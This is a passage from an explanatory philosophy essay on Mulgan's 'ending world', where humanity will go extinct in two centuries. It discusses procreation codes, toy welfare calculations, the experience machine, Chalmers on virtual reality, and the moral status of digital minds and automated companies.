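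In *From Brad to worse*, Mulgan (2022) argues that the ending world challenges this commitment to procreative liberty. If people are free to choose, despair in the early years could lead so many to remain childless that those who are born have nobody to run the hospitals. Later, couples who badly want a baby might have one in year 190, about ten years before extinction. But pressing people to have children also raises problems. In a related paper on starships, Mulgan noted that women would bear most of the burdens of keeping a small population going, and a code that required births in the ending world would burden them in the same way. Having a baby mainly to staff a hospital would also violate Weinberg's Motivation Restriction.

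### Stop, continue or shrink?

One possible code tells people to stop having children now. It resembles Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that makes everyone alive better off but infertile. McMahan thinks taking the pill would make things worse because of the good lives it would prevent. Roberts thinks extinction would be neither better nor worse in itself, other things being equal. She also doubts that people could be better off in a world where no one can have a baby or enjoy anyone else's.

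In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Elizabeth Finneron-Burns answers as a contractualist, for whom acts are right when they can be justified to each person they affect. She considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. A voluntary end to births kills nobody, so on her view its wrongness would depend on the distress and hardship it caused. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), reply that contractualists need not exclude merely possible people.

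Mulgan considered the same question in a 2018 talk, "What Exactly Is Wrong with Human Extinction?", published in the conference volume *Utility, Progress, and Technology* (Schefczyk and Schmidt-Petri, eds., 2021). In his example, deadly cosmic rays will sterilise the Earth in two hundred years, but a few people could escape on starships if everyone else accepted a much poorer life. The people who stay behind could object to that sacrifice. The distant descendants who would benefit could not object if the ships never left, because they would then never exist. Contractualists can therefore permit the starships but seem unable to require them. For utilitarians, if humanity might survive for billions of years, even a small chance of saving it seems to outweigh any loss to people now. Mulgan thought that contractualists gave too little weight to extinction and utilitarians too much.

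The utilitarian view is much less extreme in the ending world, which has no starships. At most two centuries of human life are at stake, so the misery of the last generation is no longer negligible compared with the total.

A second code tells people to keep having children to the end. Its supporters need to show that a longer human history would be good for the people in it, at least if they agree with Mulgan about another of his cases. In that case, a hundred million people could enjoy good lives for one century, or they could be thawed from cold storage a hundred at a time in each of a thousand centuries and have worse lives. Mulgan finds the second plan much worse, even though it keeps humanity going for another 99,900 years.

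Under the third code, people should have fewer children in each generation. Fewer people would be alive at the end, but they would have to keep a complex society running. Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* suggests that a shrinking population could enjoy rising living standards for a long time, and cites an estimate by the novelist Charlie Stross that a modern civilisation needs at least 100 million people. A population of 8 billion that halved every generation would fall to 125 million in generation 7 and about 63 million in generation 8, dropping below Stross's threshold just as the end arrived.

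### The last generation's complaint

A toy example, which is not part of Mulgan's theory, illustrates the comparison. Suppose each generation's lives are worth +3 in total, except the last generation's, which are worth −5. Then *k* generations are worth 3(*k* − 1) − 5, which is −5 for one generation, −2 for two, +1 for three and +16 for eight.

Generation 1 already exists, so it cannot choose a total of zero. If it stops having children, it becomes the last generation and the total is −5. Each further generation adds 3, so having a second generation improves the total even though the total only becomes positive with the third.

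In the shrinking population, each later generation is half as large as the one before. We can read the numbers as values for a generation of the original size.

| Code | Last generation | Size of last generation | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| Continue to the end | 8 | 1 | +16 |
| Halve each generation | 8 | 1/128 | +5.9 |

Someone who simply adds up welfare will choose to continue. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off may prefer to shrink, which is the better choice if the last generation's suffering counts a little more than three times as much as other people's happiness. Discounting future welfare would favour continuing, but most utilitarians reject it. At 5 per cent a year, a child's pain in year 190 would count for about one 6,500th of the same pain in year 10, only because it came later.

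A contractualist will ask who gets the extra 3. When a generation has children instead of being the last, its own score rises by 8, from −5 to +3, but its children get the −5 it would have had. The children can complain that they were born into bad lives so that their parents could have good ones. Pointing to the happy generations in between will not satisfy them. Roberts thinks no one could make up for leaving one kitten to suffer by bringing twenty happy kittens into existence.

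Consequentialists can reply that some generation has to be last. If generation 1 stops, its members lose 8 compared with what they could have had, which is more than the 5 that generation 8 loses by being born. On these numbers, even someone who compares complaints one by one has some reason to continue having children. Consequentialists might add that if people did not know which of the eight generations they would belong to, they would accept a seven in eight chance of +3 and a one in eight chance of −5, which averages +2. This second reply is weaker because no child in the ending world faces that gamble, since its parents know what year it is.

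The first reply works only if being the last generation is as bad early on as it is at the end, which seems unlikely. If births stopped around year 125, the youngest people would have nearly full lives, although they would grow old with nobody younger to help them. If births continued, generation 7 would die between the ages of 25 and 50, so a score of +3 for its lives is generous. If generations 6, 7 and 8 are instead worth +1, −2 and −5, and being the last generation in year 125 is worth −1, then continuing to the end gives a total of 9 and stopping after generation 5 gives 11. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a consequentialist could agree with the last generation's complaint and teach a code under which people have children freely for about a century and then stop.

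The last generation also cannot find much consolation in being needed, because nobody's birth can save humanity in the ending world. Mulgan suggested that people on a starship might find meaning in their hard lives because humanity's survival depended on them. At the end of that paper, he proposed combining the two theories, so that people weigh what they owe to particular individuals against a duty to promote future well-being. He did not say how to weigh them, which a couple in year 150 would need to know when deciding whether to have a child who could have fifty good years.

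## Would a virtual or digital future be a better ending?

Whether a child born in year 150 would have fifty good years depends on the society it is born into. Mulgan's sixth lecture, "Post-Cataclysm Utopias", discusses ideal societies, and the third debate, "Virtual Endings and Digital Futures", follows it. The publisher's summary of *Philosophy for an ending world* lists "the desirability of escaping into virtual realities" among the book's topics, but does not report what the speakers conclude about that or about utopias. Mulgan's earlier work and the wider literature suggest what arguments they could make.

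### An ideal society with an end date

Writers of utopias have usually wanted them to last. In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), the traveller who describes the island praises its institutions partly because they seem likely to last for ever. In *A Modern Utopia* (1905), H. G. Wells preferred a society that keeps changing, as one stage in a long ascent. Rawls expected just institutions to raise living standards modestly with each generation.

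In the ending world, permanence is impossible. Growth can continue for a while, but a power station that takes ten years to build and thirty to repay its cost is worth starting in year 100 but not in year 180. Progress can also continue, since later generations may be fairer or kinder than earlier ones. However, nobody can defend a sacrifice now as a step towards a much better society in the distant future.

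A known end date makes some problems easier, such as sharing a fixed stock of gas. A society that hopes to last indefinitely would eventually run out if it burned the gas at a constant rate, however low. People in the ending world could use a two-hundredth of the stock each year and finish it on the last day, though they would still have to stop the first generation from taking more than its share. Historical injustice becomes more urgent, because nobody can put off compensating the victims of the cataclysm, or their descendants, beyond year 200. The remaining aims are ones a society can achieve at any time, such as meeting everyone's needs and treating them justly.

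An ending world might even be rich. In his 2020 book on utilitarianism, Mulgan imagines a post-scarcity society whose "cornucopia machines", an idea from a Charles Stross novel, rearrange air molecules into any object people want. He argues that such a society could still go badly. People who already have everything might block others from getting the same, because sharing such powerful technology is risky. Desires can also conflict, as when several people want to be pre-eminent, and no machine can satisfy them all. Even when people get what they want, it may be worth little, and Mulgan wonders whether they would "retreat into mindless virtual realities". That temptation would probably be stronger in the ending world, where people have fewer ambitious projects left to pursue.

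### Who dies out, and who carries on

The title of the third debate pairs "virtual" with endings and "digital" with futures, which suggests two different options. In a virtual ending, the last generations of humans live in simulated environments, but their bodies stay outside and humanity still dies out when expected. In a digital future, digital beings, such as copies of human minds or artificial intelligences, replace biological humans and may outlast them.

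Whether anything digital could last beyond year 200 depends on the catastrophe. An asteroid that destroyed the planet would destroy its computers too. The cosmic rays in Mulgan's starship example might spare well-shielded machines, which need no food. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, which Mulgan cites in his 2017 article on utilitarianism, colliding neutron stars send out a burst of gamma rays that devastates life on Earth, but people who already live as software survive. They offer biological humans the chance to join them, and many refuse.

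If Egan's software people are human, humanity can escape extinction, and his Earth is not an ending world in Mulgan's sense. If they are not human, humanity dies out and something else carries on. In a virtual ending, humanity certainly dies out, so the case for it has to rest on how well people would live in the time they have.

### Nozick's machine

The best-known argument against living in a simulation is Nozick's (1974) *The Experience Machine*, from the same book as the Wilt Chamberlain example. Nozick imagined neuropsychologists who could give people any experience they wanted. A customer would choose her experiences in advance, then float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She might feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, and she would not know that she was in a tank.

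If pleasure were all that mattered, someone offered Nozick's experience machine should plug in. Nozick thought people have good reasons not to. They want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but nobody can say whether a body in a tank is brave or kind. The machine would also confine them to a reality that other people had made. Roger Crisp, one of Mulgan's doctoral supervisors, told the New Statesman (2025) that on Nozick's view a good life has to be in contact with reality.

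The approaching end weakens only part of this case. Someone who plugs in during year 195 gives up the chance to nurse a dying neighbour, which is worth as much as ever, but not the chance to found a lasting university, because nobody has that chance by then. In year 10 she would give up nearly everything that a person would give up today. The wish to be brave or kind may matter more than usual in the last years, when other people will need brave and kind companions. People can also still be in contact with a reality that humans did not make, because only humanity is ending. If Mulgan is right that the universe has a purpose unrelated to human beings, that purpose will outlast them.

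The machine could also hide the coming extinction from its users by giving them the experience of a human future that lasts millions of years. This would be another form of Scheffler's drug, and it is open to the same objection.

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along and could now leave. Just under half chose to stay when told nothing about their real life, compared with 87 per cent when told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. These stated choices may not be good ones, but they suggest that many people's attachment to reality weakens when reality is bad enough, which would strengthen the case for a virtual ending if the final decades were miserable. They also suggest that children who grew up in a simulation might not want to leave it.

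### Chalmers's reply

Unlike Nozick's customers, people could enter a virtual world without deceiving themselves. In *The Virtual and the Real*, Chalmers (2018) defends virtual digitalism, the view that virtual objects are real digital objects. The rival view, virtual fictionalism, treats them as fictional. For Chalmers, a virtual cat is not a biological cat, but it exists as data in a computer, and someone who sees it need not be under an illusion. He concludes that life in a virtual world can be valuable in much the same way as life outside one.

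A New Statesman reviewer of Chalmers's later book *Reality+* (2022) explained how this applies to action. People who write books or make friends through avatars, the figures that represent them in a virtual world, really do write books and make friends. Unlike users of Nozick's experience machine, they can share their world with other people, decide freely what to do there, and know that it is virtual. In *The Virtual as the Digital*, Chalmers (2019) focused especially on worlds that people experience as virtual. A virtual ending could be like that, since its inhabitants would not need to forget where they were or what year it was.

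This goes a long way towards answering Nozick's worries about action and character, though it does less to satisfy the wish to be in touch with something that people did not make. It answers those worries only if the other people are real. The reviewer doubted that anyone could find true friendship in a simulation whose designers had programmed every character to love them, and thought that Chalmers would agree.

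Champagne (2024) defends the distinction between virtual and real against Chalmers, while accepting that a person might be unable to tell them apart at a given moment. In the ending world, the difference would eventually show, because a virtual sky can stay blue throughout year 200 but will vanish when the catastrophe reaches the computers or the people connected to them. If Chalmers is right, the last generations could live well in virtual worlds, but they could not survive longer there than outside them.

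Chalmers told MIXED's *Virtual Reality is Real* that virtual reality could be a "safe haven" if wars or disasters made ordinary life much worse, but that people need to stay anchored in physical reality and treat it well. They also have a practical reason to do so. Carrigan (2022), in *The ontology of virtual worlds*, objects that even people immersed around the clock depend on outside structures to support their bodies and keep them connected. Nozick told his readers to ignore the question of who would service the machines if everybody plugged in, but people in the ending world would have to answer it, especially if falling births left them with few young workers.

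Suppose, to use an invented ratio, that one worker can look after fifty people immersed in a virtual world. If everyone took turns, each person would come out to work for about one week a year. This rota would keep everybody in some contact with the real world and with people who need them. But it would be a poor way to bring up children, who need care every week and cannot choose for themselves whether to go in. A virtual ending is therefore easier to defend for the last few decades, after births have stopped, than for the whole two centuries.

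### Would digital beings be survivors?

Digital beings might continue after the last human dies, but if they are not conscious, nobody will be there to experience that future. Machines could go on composing music and repairing roads without anything going well or badly for them.

Jon Garthoff's argument about companies can also be applied to digital beings that could reason but were not conscious. Mansell, Ferguson and colleagues, in *Rethinking Corporate Agency in Business, Philosophy and Law*, summarise his view that only beings who can feel pleasure and pain have moral standing, which roughly means having rights, while any being that can think about reasons and act on them has obligations. Garthoff holds that companies have obligations but no standing, because they can deliberate as groups but are not conscious. The same would be true of these digital beings. They might owe care to the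 last humans, but nobody would owe anything to them, and it would do them no good to survive.

Other philosophers, including Bostrom and Shulman (2023) in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, are more open to the idea that sentience, sapience or something else might give a digital mind moral or political status. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Bostrom and Shulman also point out that biology limits how long humans can live and how much joy they can feel, but digital minds might not have these limits. A digital mind might even have a long future without surviving the catastrophe. If it ran a hundred times as fast as a human brain, it would experience 20,000 years in the two centuries before the catastrophe.

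Mulgan explains that utilitarians count well-being equally whatever species it belongs to, so they would have reason to welcome conscious digital beings even if those beings had no connection with humanity. But this would bring back the extreme demands that the ending world seemed to remove. If digital beings might flourish for billions of years, creating them could justify almost any sacrifice from the remaining humans, just as the starships could.

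For humanity to survive in any sense, the digital beings would also have to continue human lives or traditions. If they knew nothing about humans, they would be no more our heirs than the civilisation Kauppinen imagines, which descends from babies raised by animals. A copy of a human mind has a stronger claim to be our heir, because it would seem to remember a human life. New digital minds could also be heirs if humans brought them up with human languages, music and laws. Children are new people too, and under Mulgan's proposal for moral transformation even biological descendants would not keep all their ancestors' values.

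Digital heirs would restore the point of some projects but not others. A historian of the Bulgarian army, one of Scheffler's examples, could hope for readers even after humans die out in year 200. Scheffler's cancer researcher would still have no future patients to help, because digital beings have no cells.

People considering having their minds copied also have to ask whether they would survive the process. Nicholas Agar argued in a 2014 chapter, which Mulgan cites in his 2017 article, that it would be irrational to replace one's brain with a computer copy. The person would die if John Searle is right that running a program is not enough for consciousness, and she could expect a long life without the procedure, thanks to the advanced medicine of the time.

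In the ending world, the second half of this argument weakens as the date of extinction approaches. Suppose a woman could live another hundred years as a copy, and cares only about how many years she lives. If she has sixty biological years left, she should refuse unless she is more than 60 per cent confident that the copy would be her and would be conscious. If she has one month left, any chance above one in 1,200 is enough. She would therefore do best to wait. By the same calculation, a society has no reason to move everyone into computers early, when people still have long lives to lose.

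### Companies without people

In a 2017 article, years before *Philosophy for an Ending World*, Mulgan argued that utilitarians need a theory flexible enough for digital and virtual futures as well as broken ones. The moral code people teach the next generation matters for both virtual and digital futures. Children who learn that pleasure is the only good have no reason to stay out of Nozick's experience machine, and children who learn that only living bodies can be conscious have no reason to be kind to digital beings. Mulgan's 2020 book adds that we don't know what matters, which is a reason to teach children to think about such questions rather than give them a fixed answer.

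Mulgan also considered a digital future worse than an empty one, a world dominated by corporate groups with no regard for human beings. In *Corporate Agency and Possible Futures* (2019), he wanted to give future people the moral resources to avoid it. He asked how philosophers in broken or digital futures would rethink whether groups such as companies are agents. His answer was "moralised extreme collectivism", which grants full moral personhood to corporate groups that reliably respond to moral reasons, and to no other groups. As Mansell and colleagues explain, he would deny that unreliable groups are agents at all, and he pointed to business corporations' disproportionate part in climate change.

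In year 180, an automated company might run the hospitals. If it reliably responded to moral reasons, it would keep the wards heated even when it could sell the electricity for more elsewhere. On Mulgan's view, such a company could be a full moral person. Garthoff would say that it has duties to the patients but no rights of its own, because it feels nothing. Their disagreement would matter a great deal after the last patient died, because if Garthoff is right, only equipment would be left, and nothing of moral importance would survive in the company.

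Denying agency to unreliable groups may also let them off too lightly, since it is hard to blame something that is not an agent. Garrath Williams, another philosopher whom Mansell and colleagues discuss, notes a similar oddity. If agents who respond poorly to moral reasons are less responsible for what they do, then a company with second-rate executives is less to blame for its misdeeds. Mulgan could reply that people can still blame the executives and can take power away from a company without first blaming it. Both remedies need people to apply them, so humans in the ending world would have to decide which groups to trust while they were still alive to reverse the decision.
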